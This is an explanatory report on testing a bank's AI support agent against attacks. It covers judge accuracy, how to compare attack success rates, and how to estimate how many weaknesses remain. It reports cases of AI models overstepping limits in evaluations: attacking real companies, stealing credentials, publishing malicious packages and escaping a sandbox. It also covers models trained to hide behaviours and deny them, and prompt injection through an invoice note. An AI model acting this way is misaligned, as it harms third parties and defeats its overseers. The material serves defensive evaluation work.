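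A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. Another option is to rerun the test with fresh attacks after an alarm and act only if the second result is also bad. If the two runs are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.25% a night, or about 7% over 30 nights. The chance of catching a real rise also falls, from 80% to 64%. The bank has to choose between these errors, and engineers may soon start overriding a gate that stops releases for no reason every few weeks.

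Results from replayed attacks are easier to act on. If an attack that has reliably failed for months gets a refund, an engineer can read the conversation, check the judge's verdict and look for the cause without waiting for the overall rate to change.

### Testing a copy or the live system

The bank can test the production system that customers use or a staging system, a copy kept for trying out changes. Testing in staging is meant to keep successful attacks away from real customers, but the copy may differ from production. It may have last month's policy documents, lack a filter or use a stand-in payment service that approves everything.

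A production test covers what customers use, including any change the supplier made overnight. But every attack uses paid model calls, competes with customers for capacity, and could set off the bank's fraud alarms. A successful attack may pay out real money or send a real customer's records to the testing vendor. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's buying criteria include safe sandboxes for destructive actions and logs that can replay a multi-step attack. Buyers should also expect a specific answer on whether outside model providers receive customer data.

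For most deployers, it probably makes sense to run the full test in staging and a small set of harmless checks in production, using accounts the bank controls. The same checks can also run in staging. If an attack repeatedly fails in staging but works in production, that points to a difference between the two environments, which the bank needs to find before it relies on the full test. For comparisons over time, Promptfoo advises testing the same environment each time.

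### When the test environment isn't sealed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. These were tests of how well a model can hack, not enterprise scans of a customer-service application, and the models ran without the security filters that Anthropic puts on its released products. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's machine. Each was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

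Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

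Anthropic's first review of the logs covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

In July, Anthropic saw the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September it also attributed them to the models' behavior, because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and acted recklessly to finish the task. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the connection was open, and careful checks beforehand would have helped expose it.

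Anthropic asks its testing partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment that might be false. Testers should also confirm that the task is possible, because an agent that can't reach its target may look elsewhere. A monitor should end any run that exceeds its limits.

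A scan of a bank's support agent is much less dangerous, since the attacker normally writes chat messages and doesn't try to break into machines. But the agent has tools, so if the staging copy still holds a live payment key or a connection to the real email service, a successful attack could move real money or email real customers. Before each run, the bank should confirm that a forbidden action fails from inside the copy, such as a one-cent payment through the live system to an account the bank owns.

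Checking the connection doesn't remove the need for monitoring. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a test in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used that access to take unauthorized actions.

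### Does continuous testing reduce incidents?

There seems to be no published study, beyond vendors' and developers' accounts of their own work, showing that continuous testing reduces incidents or speeds up repairs. Srivastava and colleagues' statement that automated red teaming is "no longer optional" is a recommendation. OpenAI's account of Atlas is evidence that automated attacks can find faults worth fixing. Measuring how many incidents the testing prevented would require a comparison, for example between similar applications that adopted continuous testing at different times.

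Maiorano's study comes closest to measuring results, but it provides little support for safety testing in particular. The gate issued a rejection in two of the 38 runs, both at the start and both for failing to cite sources. Removing the safety measure would not have changed any decision. The assistant was still in staging, so the study can't show whether customers later had fewer problems.

Repair times would also need careful reporting. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026), which concerns ordinary software weaknesses, warns that a few very slow repairs can make the average misleading. If the bank fixed nine faults in a day each and took 200 days to fix the tenth, its average would be about 21 days. The median and the age of the oldest open fault would give a manager a better idea of how long customers are exposed.

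## Judging attacks and comparing success rates

Every result of a testing tool depends on a judge's decision about which attacks succeeded, and the judge's mistakes can skew the measured success rate in either direction. A judge that wrongly counts a small share of failed attacks as successes can make a well-defended system look several times as vulnerable as it is. A judge that misses successful attacks makes a system look safer than it is.

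### String-matching judges and model judges

A string-matching judge looks for particular words. A common version searches the reply for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help with that", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This method costs almost nothing, always gives the same verdict on the same reply, and lets an engineer see exactly why a reply passed or failed. But it ignores context. Brokman and colleagues, who compared four open-source testing tools at Fujitsu Research in late 2024, describe an attacker who got a model to play a character without moral standards. The model replied that it was "able and willing to make unethical content", but the tool recorded a safe response because its rule treated "unethical" as a sign of refusal. A similar rule could misclassify a bank agent's reply, "I can't apologize enough, and your refund is on its way", as a refusal.

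A rule that checks for refusal phrases can make the opposite error, counting a harmless answer as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such answer, in which a model responded to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story was false.

A model judge is a language model that reads the reply, usually together with the attacker's goal, and gives a verdict or a score. Some are general chat models working from written instructions, and others are classifiers trained only to label replies. Both can use context, but they can also misapply their instructions. In another of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the attacker asked for two answers to a question about hiding one's digital tracks. The model refused in the first answer and gave advice in the second. The judge acknowledged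 the advice in its explanation but still ruled the attack a failure because the reply contained a refusal.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured how easily a refusal can mislead a judge by adding one sentence of refusal to the start of harmful replies that each judge had correctly flagged. Three small general-purpose models then reversed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. A classifier built for HarmBench, the public collection of harmful requests, reversed its verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. A bank that used one of the general-purpose models as its judge might therefore miss an agent that first declined a refund and then granted it in the same reply.

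### Four tools and one model

Brokman and colleagues ran about 5,000 attack prompts from garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against four models: Cohere's Command R, Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They labelled just over 1,000 of the replies by hand and compared their labels with the tools' verdicts. All four tools made errors. In the worst case, garak had an error rate of 37% in detecting successful attacks. The language models that Giskard and PyRIT used as judges were more reliable than the string matching that garak mostly used at the time.

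The tools also reported very different jailbreak success rates for the same model, Command R: 73% with garak, 57% with Giskard, 51% with CyberSecEval and 8% with PyRIT. A buyer could have concluded that the model was very vulnerable to jailbreaks or fairly robust, depending on which tool they used.

Judge errors probably explain only part of this range. The margin of error on garak's figure was about 17%, far too small to bring 73% down to 8%. Each tool also drew jailbreak prompts from its own collection, and garak sent 802, PyRIT 310 and Giskard 90. These results are out of date, since they describe versions from the second half of 2024, but tools still differ in which attacks they send and how they judge them.

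A later comparison held more of these things constant. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran Promptfoo, PyRIT, Dreadnode and DeepTeam on the same 46 scenarios in ten agent applications, with the same goals and message limit for every tool. They judged success with a separate program that checked each application's records, rather than relying on the tools' own verdicts. The success rates ranged only from 21.0% to 25.4%. The tools and targets weren't the same as Fujitsu's, so this doesn't prove why the earlier figures were so far apart, but it is what one would expect if much of the spread came from different attack lists and judges.

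### How accurate are newer judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic recent result. The researchers collected human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. They then tested four published judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. Many of the judges did little better than guessing. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Moving the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" didn't solve the problem.

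The study's numbers are inconsistent. One passage gives the total as 6,442 replies, but the separate counts add up to 6,642, of which 5,205 (78%) were harmless. Another passage appears to swap the percentages of harmful and harmless replies.

The study's main limitation is that people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of the replies in many tests. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to flagged replies. If 95% of a bank agent's replies were refusals that any judge would classify correctly, and the judge classified 55% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy would be almost 98%.

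The engineers, however, spend their time on the flagged replies, and the study is a warning about those because people judged 78% of the replies StrongREJECT flagged to be harmless. That share may be unusually high because one of the attacks made up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake.

Some judges do much better on other collections of replies. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same underlying language model for the five that needed one. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. JADES's developers had created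 the first set, perhaps with the same idea of success, but JADES also ranked first on the second.

HarmBench's classifier appears in four of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Replies judged | Accuracy of HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from the set made to validate the classifier | 90% |
| Mu | 400 from five jailbreak methods, including refusals | 88% |
| Wan and colleagues | 1,040 from one attack on two models | 97% |
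| Schwinn and colleagues | Replies to plain requests that another judge had flagged, from two models | 45% and 58% |

The highest accuracy in the table partly reflects how few attacks succeeded. Only 48 of the 1,040 replies that Wan and colleagues labelled were real successes, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 95% of the time. The classifier missed 21 of the 48. Because accuracy depends so heavily on the mix of replies, a buyer should ask separately what share of real successes the judge catches and what share of failed attacks it wrongly flags.

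*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives both error rates for a current judge. The judge uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and flags the reply only if all three scores are high enough. Against 600 human labels, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers rechecked only the labels that disagreed with the judge, which can raise agreement but not lower it.

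A strict judge like this suits FAR.AI's aim of showing convincingly that a model can be broken. A bank that wants to find every hole in its refund process might prefer a judge that misses fewer successful attacks but raises more false alarms. The bank would also have to measure the judge's errors itself, because these studies mostly cover requests for plainly harmful material, not disputed refunds.

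### How judge errors change the measured rate

A short calculation shows how these errors affect the attack success rate. Let a be the true rate, the share of attacks that actually succeed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successful.

The judge's correct flags make up TPR × a of all attacks. The other 1 − a of the attacks fail, and the judge wrongly flags FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives

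expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Suppose the bank's tool makes 10,000 attacks and 1% of them succeed. The judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, so it flags 90 of the 100 successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures. The tool reports 585 findings, a success rate of 5.9%, and about 85% of the findings are false.

This judge is ordinary, and its false findings outnumber the real ones because failed attacks outnumber successful ones by 99 to 1. The imbalance also hides improvements. If the bank's developers halve the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from 5.9% to 5.4%, and a manager watching the trend might conclude that the work achieved little.

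When many attacks succeed, the judge's missed successes matter more than its false alarms. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues report, a system with a true attack success rate of 1% would have a measured rate of about 3%, while one with a true rate of 50% would have a measured rate of about 39%. The judge's errors therefore make the two systems look more alike, reducing the ratio between their success rates from 50 to about 13.

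Gao's results show how far missed successes can distort a success rate. People found about 45% of the 596 replies harmful. The error rates in the paper imply that, on the same replies, HarmBench's classifier would have reported a success rate of about 53%, and the three general-purpose models about 36%, 8% and 3%. These three models were small, and Gao hadn't tuned their instructions, so better judges should come closer to the human figure.

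### Correcting for judge errors

If the bank knows both error rates, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

In the example, (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 1%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model judges. Nobody knows the error rates exactly, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have labelled.

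*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's TPR and FPR are close together, which means the judge barely distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. If a judge flags 55% of successes and 45% of failures, the formula divides by only 0.10, so a chance error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, and no other calculation can correct the result because the judge's flags contain no information about which attacks succeeded.

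Even a good judge can make the estimated success rate unreliable if successes are rare. Suppose the bank measures a success rate of 5.85% and believes that its judge's FPR is 5%. If the FPR is really 4%, the true success rate is about 2.2%. If it is really 6%, the formula gives a negative success rate, which is impossible. To estimate an FPR of about 5% to within one percentage point, the bank would need people to label roughly 1,800 failed attacks.

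The judge's error rates must also come from replies like those in the test. Using one calibration set for several systems assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them, which often isn't true. Timm and colleagues' judge missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. It also counted 7.6% of failed attacks involving chemical threats as successful, compared with less than 3% in every other area.

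A simpler correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Schwinn and colleagues did this for attacks on one small model, and the method with the highest reported success rate fell to last place. This needs labels only for flagged replies, but it removes false alarms without adding back the successes the judge missed. In Gao's data, 94% of one model's flags were right, but it caught only 17% of the harmful replies. Multiplying by precision would lower the measured rate from about 8.4% to 7.9%, further from the true 45%.

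When successes are rare, the bank may do better to have people read every flagged reply. Reading 585 replies at a minute each would take about ten hours. If the readers make no mistakes, they will confirm 90 successes and discard the rest, so the judge's FPR no longer affects the count. The bank will also have 90 real faults to fix, which is more useful than a corrected percentage. It can then label a random sample of the unflagged replies to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

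### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), all from Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of attack success rates often make the same kind of mistake as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. A higher survival rate on the new drug would not show that it was better, because the rates cover different periods.

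A deployer can compare two success rates if the tests used the same attack goals, the same criterion for success and the same way of counting attempts, and if the judge made similar errors in both. The attacks don't have to be identical. An adaptive attacker will say different things to different systems, and the comparison can still be fair if the attacker had the same goals and resources each time.

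**Counting attempts.** One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods of attacking Meta's Llama 2. For the method that scored 89%, the testers generated 392 replies to each request, by sampling eight times at each of 49 settings, and then picked the most promising one. For the method that scored 31%, they generated a single reply. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, and the replies were independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 would be

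1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies at random, and a single flag counted as a success, 392 tries would produce a success rate of 98% against a system that had never produced a harmful reply.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They put 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, without any jailbreak, and generated 50 replies to each at a high temperature, the setting that controls randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, with roughly 50 tries per request, the best method reached 88% on the same model and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works after many tries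 should first show that it beats repeating the request without it.

In another experiment by the Microsoft researchers, the average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% across most temperature settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, so no one could have predicted the 49-reply rate from the single-reply rate alone.

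**Choosing goals.** Another problem was that many of the 160 requests weren't harmful. They were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one of the adult content requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly wouldn't have, and the other seven were borderline. Several asked only whether the model could do something, without asking it to do it. The earlier study had concluded that jailbreaks succeeded particularly often in this category despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

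This also affects the 83% figure, which comes from the same 160 requests. Some of those "successes" were presumably good answers to reasonable questions. The comparison with the jailbreak methods is still useful because they were tested on the same requests, but 83% is a poor estimate of how often the model would do something harmful. A bank would make the same mistake if it included "How do I dispute a payment?" among its fraud attempts and counted every helpful answer as a failure.

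Comparisons between attack categories can also mislead when the attacks differ in skill. If the data-theft attacks are crude and the refund attacks are skilful, a higher success rate for refunds doesn't show that the agent protects data better than money.

**Defining success.** Many researchers never state what they count as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm, while only five developed their own. They then had eight judges score the same replies from two Llama models. People found that the attack worked on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. Llama 3 looked safer than Llama 2 when scored by HarmBench's classifier, which put the rates at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, but more dangerous when scored by OpenAI's moderation filter,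 which put them at 3.5% and 7.7%.

One reason was that the classifier missed many pieces of fake news and fake reviews. Another was that the moderation filter received only the reply, not the request, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Even with a single judge, the success rate depended heavily on the cutoff. When a model scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. One researcher did all the human labelling, so the reference figures are also open to dispute.

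Agents that take actions raise the same question. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a note on an invoice led a banking assistant to select the attacker as the payee. The assistant then asked the customer to confirm the payment, and the test ended there. The researchers counted only completed payments, so they did not count the attack as a success. A bank might reasonably count it as a failure of its agent, because a customer in a hurry could have confirmed the payment.

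Evaluators also need a rule for counting partial successes. PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo tied in that study with 35 successes each in 138 runs, but the count included runs that leaked only some of the protected information. PyRIT achieved its full goal in 29 runs, Dreadnode in 27 and Promptfoo in 25. Counting only full successes would have separated them, although differences this small could easily be due to chance.

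Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For the first system, the judge could correctly identify 76% of successes and wrongly flag 16% of failures, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the second, it could correctly identify 90% and wrongly flag 30%, which gives 60%. The second system looks much less safe, but only because the judge's error rates differ between the two. This could happen if one system tends to write long, hedged answers and the other writes short ones.

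### Two vendor reports

Suppose the bank is choosing between two ready-made support agents, A and B. Each seller provides a report from its own testing vendor.

| | Report on agent A | Report on agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 3% (30 of 1,000 goals) | 30% (60 of 200 goals) |
| Goals | Public list of harmful requests, mostly about weapons, malware and hate speech | Refund fraud and theft of customer data, based on a retail bank's policies |
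| Evidence of success | A model judge finds harmful content in the reply | A rule finds a forbidden payment or data leak in the records of a test copy |
| Attempts | One per goal | Up to ten per goal, and one success is enough |

The reports meet none of the three basic conditions, so Agent A's apparent tenfold advantage in safety is unreliable. Agent A's test contained no refund requests, so an agent that refused every question about weapons but paid every false refund claim could have scored the same 3%.

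The two tests also judge success differently. If the model judge in agent A's test wrongly counted 2% of failed attacks as successes, about 20 of the 30 successes recorded against agent A would be false. The rule in agent B's test should raise few false alarms, but it can't detect bad advice or anything else that leaves no trace in the records.

The bank may be able to adjust for the number of attempts. If agent B's vendor kept a log of every attempt, the bank can count only the first attempt at each goal. Suppose 14 of the 200 first attempts worked. Agent B's one-attempt rate would then be 7%, much closer to agent A's 3%. The adjustment doesn't work in the other direction, because nobody tried agent A more than once per goal. If the same 30 goals would always work and the others never would, its ten-attempt rate would still be 3%. If every goal had a 3% chance on each attempt, the rate would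 be

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

Even 7% against 3% isn't a fair comparison, since the goals and the evidence of success still differ. Agent A might well do worse in a fair test. To choose between the agents, the bank should connect both to the same test copy of its systems and give them the same refund rules. It should then run the 200 banking goals against each, with ten attempts per goal and the same check of the records. It can compare the results goal by goal and put a confidence interval on the difference.

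If the sellers won't allow such a test, the bank can ask for the list of goals, the definition of success, the judge's error rates and a log of every attempt. It should ask for the same details behind any composite score. The logs matter most, because Chouldechova and colleagues found, when they tried to reanalyse published results, that a flawed comparison often can't be repaired without logs.

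## How much of the risk a test covers

Even a complete log shows only what a tool tried, and a buyer also needs to know what it didn't try. Sellers and researchers use "coverage" to mean three different things: the number of prompts a tool sends, the number of categories it tests from a published list of risks, and the share of a system's real weaknesses that it finds. A bank that wants to know what a fraudster could still do after the test needs the third, the only one the tool can't simply count.

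### Prompts, categories and weaknesses

Software can easily turn 20 false refund stories into 10,000 prompts by rewording, translating and encoding them. But if the agent's flaw is that it changes a customer's phone number without checking who is asking, all 10,000 may fail to reveal it.

Large public collections can be narrow too. Kaur compared two of the best known, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. For similarity in wording, the collections' prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real messages. Some difference is expected, because most of the real messages were ordinary and the collections imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a fairer comparison. Until one exists, it is hard to know how far a clean result on these collections applies to real attackers.

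Testers can also check a tool's coverage against a published list of risk categories, but a tick may mean only that the tool has at least one test in the category. OWASP publishes a Top 10 list of risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection first, and a separate list for agents. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. These lists help testers notice areas that nobody has thought to test. *AIRTBench* (2025), by Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, matches 70 hacking puzzles from Dreadnode to OWASP's language-model list and ATLAS. A checklist would give the same tick to prompt injection, which twenty of the puzzles involve, and to data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), which only one involves.

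Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition of coverage in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They count a category as covered only if at least one prompt caused a failure in it. Their tool covered all six of their categories on an open model from OpenAI, but it could have done so with only one failure in each. No tool could score 100% on a system that had no failures to find in one of the categories. The categories include data theft and misuse of tools, but a bank would still have to add tests for its own refund rules.

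The share of weaknesses found is a simple fraction:

coverage = weaknesses found ÷ weaknesses that exist.

The test shows how many weaknesses it found, but nobody knows how many the agent has in total, because a bank with a full list wouldn't need the test. Rare failures are the hardest to count. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper on red teaming in computer security, points out that testers often don't know how to look for them.

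It is also unclear what counts as one weakness. If a hundred prompts get a refund because the agent never checks for a matching purchase, the bank has one weakness and a hundred ways to exploit it. A workable rule is to count findings as one weakness if a single fix would resolve them all.

The total may also be so large that the fraction means little. In *The Undiscovered* (2015), a column on software security, Geer asks whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one of six is an improvement, but fixing one of six thousand changes almost nothing. The evidence from ordinary software is mixed. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites one study that found no clear decline in vulnerabilities in mature software and another that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. For a bank's agent, the answer probably depends on the kind of weakness.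 The wordings that might persuade a language model are practically unlimited, but the agent has a limited number of tools, permissions and refund rules.

Even the true share of weaknesses found can mislead if every weakness counts equally. A tool that finds nine ways to make the agent rude and misses the one way to make it pay unlimited refunds has found 90% of the weaknesses but very little of the risk. The bank should therefore estimate coverage separately for the failures that would cost it the most.

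### Planting known weaknesses

The total number of weaknesses is unknown, so one way to test the tool is to create some on purpose and see how many it finds. The bank's developers might plant 20 in a copy of the agent, for example by deleting a refund limit, giving the agent access to too many accounts, or adding an out-of-date policy document. They shouldn't tell whoever runs the tool what they changed.

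If the tool finds 12 of the 20 planted weaknesses, its detection rate is 60%. If the same scan also finds 30 weaknesses that nobody planted, the bank can estimate that there are about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 unplanted weaknesses and that the tool missed 20 of them. This estimate is rough because only 20 weaknesses were planted. The 95% interval for the detection rate is about 36% to 81%, so the number of unplanted weaknesses could be from about 37 to 83.

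*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this on a larger scale, using models with bad behaviours instead of security holes. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny having it. An investigating agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. When it was also given transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool running its standard set of 106 starting instructions, the rate was 30.9%. The rate was highest, at 58.0%, when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the target.

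Petri's overall detection rate was lower, but its transcripts helped the agent catch models that deferred too readily to users. The agent caught them in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without. It did worse on a behaviour concerning animal welfare, which it caught in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without. A bank that chose tools by their overall detection rate might discard one that detects behaviours the others miss.

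The detection rate also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best method succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The method brought only modest gains on models that had learned from example conversations, and those gains largely disappeared when the researchers trained these models harder not to confess. The 58.0% is an average over this mix of models, so the tool's rate on a bank's agent could be much higher or lower.

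Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than natural ones, because people can only plant weaknesses they can think of. *SoK* warns that scores on injected vulnerabilities don't establish what a system can do on real software. The bank could reduce this problem by copying weaknesses from past incidents and from earlier tests by other people.

Scoring also takes care. *SkillSecurer* (2026) planted prompt injections in "skills", the instruction files that extend what an agent can do, and gave the same files to scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent. For each alarm, the researchers had to decide whether the scanner had detected the planted instruction or flagged something else in the file. They automated these decisions, and human reviewers disagreed with 12 of the 64 they checked.

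### Comparing what two tools find

Geer suggests estimating the number of software vulnerabilities with capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. To estimate how many frogs live in a pond, they catch some, mark them and let them go. They later catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the frogs.

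The same reasoning works with two testing tools. Suppose one finds 40 weaknesses in the bank's agent, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first tool found 12 of the second tool's 30, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the weaknesses, the first tool found 40% of the total, so the total is

N = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the tools found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different weaknesses out of an estimated 100, which leaves 42 that both missed. Geer recommends a small correction for chance, which lowers the estimated total to 97. Because the overlap is only 12, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 65 to 130.

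A variant needs only one tool. The bank scans the agent, repairs the weaknesses found, and scans again with the same effort. If the first scan finds 40 weaknesses, the second finds 30, and each catches the same fraction of those present, the original total was 40² ÷ (40 − 30) = 160. This method is risky for AI systems because people often repair them with guardrails tuned to recognize the tool's wording. Such a guardrail would reduce the second count without removing many weaknesses, so the estimated total would be too small.

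Comparing two tools also requires them to be independent, meaning that the second tool is no more likely to find the weaknesses the first one found than to find others. AI testing tools often aren't independent. As described earlier, garak, Giskard and Promptfoo share an attack method, and several tools can draw on HarmBench.

The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose the bank's agent really has 100 weaknesses, and both tools replay a public library that exposes the same 20. Of the other 80, the first tool finds 20 and the second finds 10, with two in common by chance. The lists still contain 40 and 30 weaknesses, but now 22 appear on both, so the formula gives a total of about 55. The tools found 48 different weaknesses, so the bank would conclude that they had found 88% of the total and missed about seven, when they had actually missed 52.

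Even two tools with entirely separate libraries could find many of the same weaknesses, because some are easy for any tool to find, and the estimated total would then be too low. If one tool specializes in refunds and the other in data leaks, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how badly shared blind spots can distort the result. The study estimated the number of actions an AI agent took from incomplete logs, which are comparable to testing tools that each miss some failures. Two of the logs had outages at the same time, so they tended to miss the same actions. When Theodoro used only those two logs, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were too low by 54 actions on average. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the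 system, raised the 10 runs to 269. The study used a single test set-up and excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, but the difference is too large for either to explain.

Theodoro also found that the estimates can fail without any sign in the output. A bank would have to look at how the tools work, especially where their attacks come from, before trusting the overlap. It would do better to compare a tool with a team of people, or with problems reported by the bank's customers and fraud department, than with a second tool that uses the same library. Geer recommends at least three independent testers. The third tester's list also lets the bank check whether two of the testers overlap more than independent testers would.

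### Counting failures that appear only once

Good–Turing estimation needs only one tool. Ecologists use it when they sample insects in a rain forest. They are likely to find few new species if nearly every insect they catch belongs to a species they have already seen many times, and more if many species have appeared only once.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the idea to fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with generated inputs to find bugs. A kind of failure takes the place of a species. As Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, explains, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is approximately

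kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of tests.

If the bank runs 1,000 attacks and sees 30 kinds of failure, eight of them only once, the estimated chance that the next attack reveals a new kind is 8 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8%. A related formula estimates how many kinds remain unseen: square the number seen once, then divide by double the number seen twice. If four kinds appeared twice, the estimate is 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 8. Another 1,000 attacks should reveal about five of those eight, an estimate the bank can use to decide whether the extra testing is worth the money.

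In experiments with a popular fuzzer on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as testing went on, even though the fuzzer was adaptive, which could have biased them. This is encouraging for AI testing tools, many of which are also adaptive, but a fuzzer can run far more tests than a bank could afford to run on a language model.

The estimate covers only what this tool could find if it kept testing in the same way. A tool that writes all its attacks in English might stop finding anything new after 500 tests, while an attacker writing in Polish could still get a refund. Böhme also points out that the estimate includes only the kinds of failure that the testers can recognize.

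False alarms can distort the calculation too, because they often appear only once. Snyk (2026), a security company, had Claude review the same code repeatedly for vulnerabilities. Claude reported 161 problems that Snyk's own scanner hadn't listed. Of these, 80 appeared in one of five identical runs and only 22 in all five. If the 80 are real, many more vulnerabilities probably remain, but if they are mistakes, further runs would mostly produce more mistakes. A bank should have someone check the failures that occurred once before putting them into the formula.

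### Have testers used these methods on AI tools?

Researchers now plant weaknesses to test AI systems and tools, as in *AuditBench* and *SkillSecurer*, but neither measures how well a commercial tool attacks a deployed chatbot or agent. The practice is older for tools that search ordinary code. *RealVuln* (2026), which compares such scanners on deliberately vulnerable programs, cites a benchmark of 36 scanners in which the best fully automated one found only 22.7% of the known vulnerabilities. AI red-teaming tools might do better or worse, but that result is a good reason not to assume that a commercial scanner finds most of the vulnerabilities in a system.

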